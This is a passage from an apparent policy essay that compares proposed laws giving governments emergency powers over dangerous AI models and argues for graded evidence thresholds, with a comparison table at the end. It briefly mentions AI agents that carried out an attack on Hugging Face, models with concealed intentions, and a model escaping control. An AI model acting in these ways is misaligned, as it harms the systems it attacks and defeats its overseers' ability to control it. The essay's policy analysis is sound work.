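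A model's aims are much harder to establish. Even the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not be certain why the agents carried it out. Lieu's bill depends partly on a model's aims, because it refers to a concealed "intention" and to goals that the developer did not intend. A trigger based on what the model did, such as accessing a system without permission, would be quicker to apply and harder to manipulate.

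Neither Lieu's proposal nor Sobel's provides for independent verification before an official acts. Under Lieu's, the secretary consults two other officials, and under Sobel's, the minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe that an emergency exists. Either official could act within hours, but could do so on a mistaken or self-interested report from a rival company.

A compromise is to let the government act on preliminary evidence for a few days while independent experts examine it. The order would lapse if they did not confirm the danger in time. This works best for measures that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a company's sales for a week. Police who have searched thousands of private computers by mistake cannot undo the intrusion, so experts should confirm the danger before a search like that unless the delay would probably be disastrous.

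The experts would need to be available before the crisis. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors could do the work because they would already know the company's systems. Chatham House, a London research institute, similarly recommends that negotiators prepare "dormant" texts for international agreements in advance because there is little time to write them in an emergency.

### Matching powers to evidence

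Under a law with a single trigger, the same standard of evidence applies to every power. A standard low enough to allow mild measures in time would also allow drastic ones on weak evidence. A graded law would give each power its own standard. Germany's state of tension is a partial precedent because it allows preparations at a lower level of danger than the state of defence requires.

The earlier formula for early action supports this idea, because a less harmful measure is worth taking at a lower probability. Suppose again that the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and that acting now would avert 400 units more than waiting. An inspection that does 0.1 units of harm is then worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 0.025 percent. The threshold is 0.25 percent for a delayed release that does 1 unit of harm, and about 11 percent for searches of private computers that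 do 50 units.

These figures are too favorable to the inspection because they are based on the assumption that it would avert as much harm as the other measures. If it averted only a tenth as much, its threshold would also be 0.25 percent. Weak evidence therefore justifies a mild power only if the power would avert enough harm.

The proposals already contain most of a graded law, in which stronger powers require more serious triggers. A credible forecast could justify demands for information and emergency exercises, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggests. A dangerous test result reproduced by independent experts could justify postponing the model's release or ordering essential services not to use it. If a model escaped, the government could suspend it. Exceptional powers, such as searches without individual warrants, would require ongoing damage or strong evidence that an attack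 was about to begin.

Such a law must let the government skip levels, because police who found the midnight plot would need the strongest powers immediately. The law should therefore define each level by the evidence required to use its powers, rather than by a sequence of events that must happen first.

Companies might also look less hard for dangers if a bad test result let the government postpone a release. Lieu avoids this problem by excluding tests altogether. A graded law would need compulsory testing by outsiders, or it would penalise the most careful companies.

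Officials may also come to use mild powers routinely, since they could slow or restrict a model on modest evidence, and people may then stop noticing when the measures grow more severe. A graded law still probably limits this risk better than a single broad trigger, which makes every power available at the first declaration. Expiry dates and published reasons would help at the lower levels too.

### The proposals compared

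The table gives the most natural reading of each proposal. Frazier's entry describes limits on powers that state governors already have.

| Proposal | Earliest stage | Decision-maker | Powers | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Precursor incident outside structured testing | Homeland security secretary | Suspend accounts, end access or shut down a model | No expiry | Reconsideration by the secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
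| NC12 (UK) | Precursor incident that compromises a relevant system | Secretary of state | Shut down AI systems or data centres | No expiry | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court relief from enforcement measures |
| Vendor directions (UK) | Capability shown in tests, and possibly a forecast | Secretary of state | Stop essential services from using a product | No expiry in the proposed clause | Consultation first, unless it would harm national security |
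| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (UK) | An acute incident or crisis | The government | Demand information, direct companies, restrict access to models | During the crisis | Not specified in Gevao's summary |
| Frazier's reforms (US states) | Independently verified danger, probably after an incident | Governor, then the legislature | Only those listed for AI emergencies | About 14 days without approval, then fixed periods | Independent findings and a vote on each renewal |
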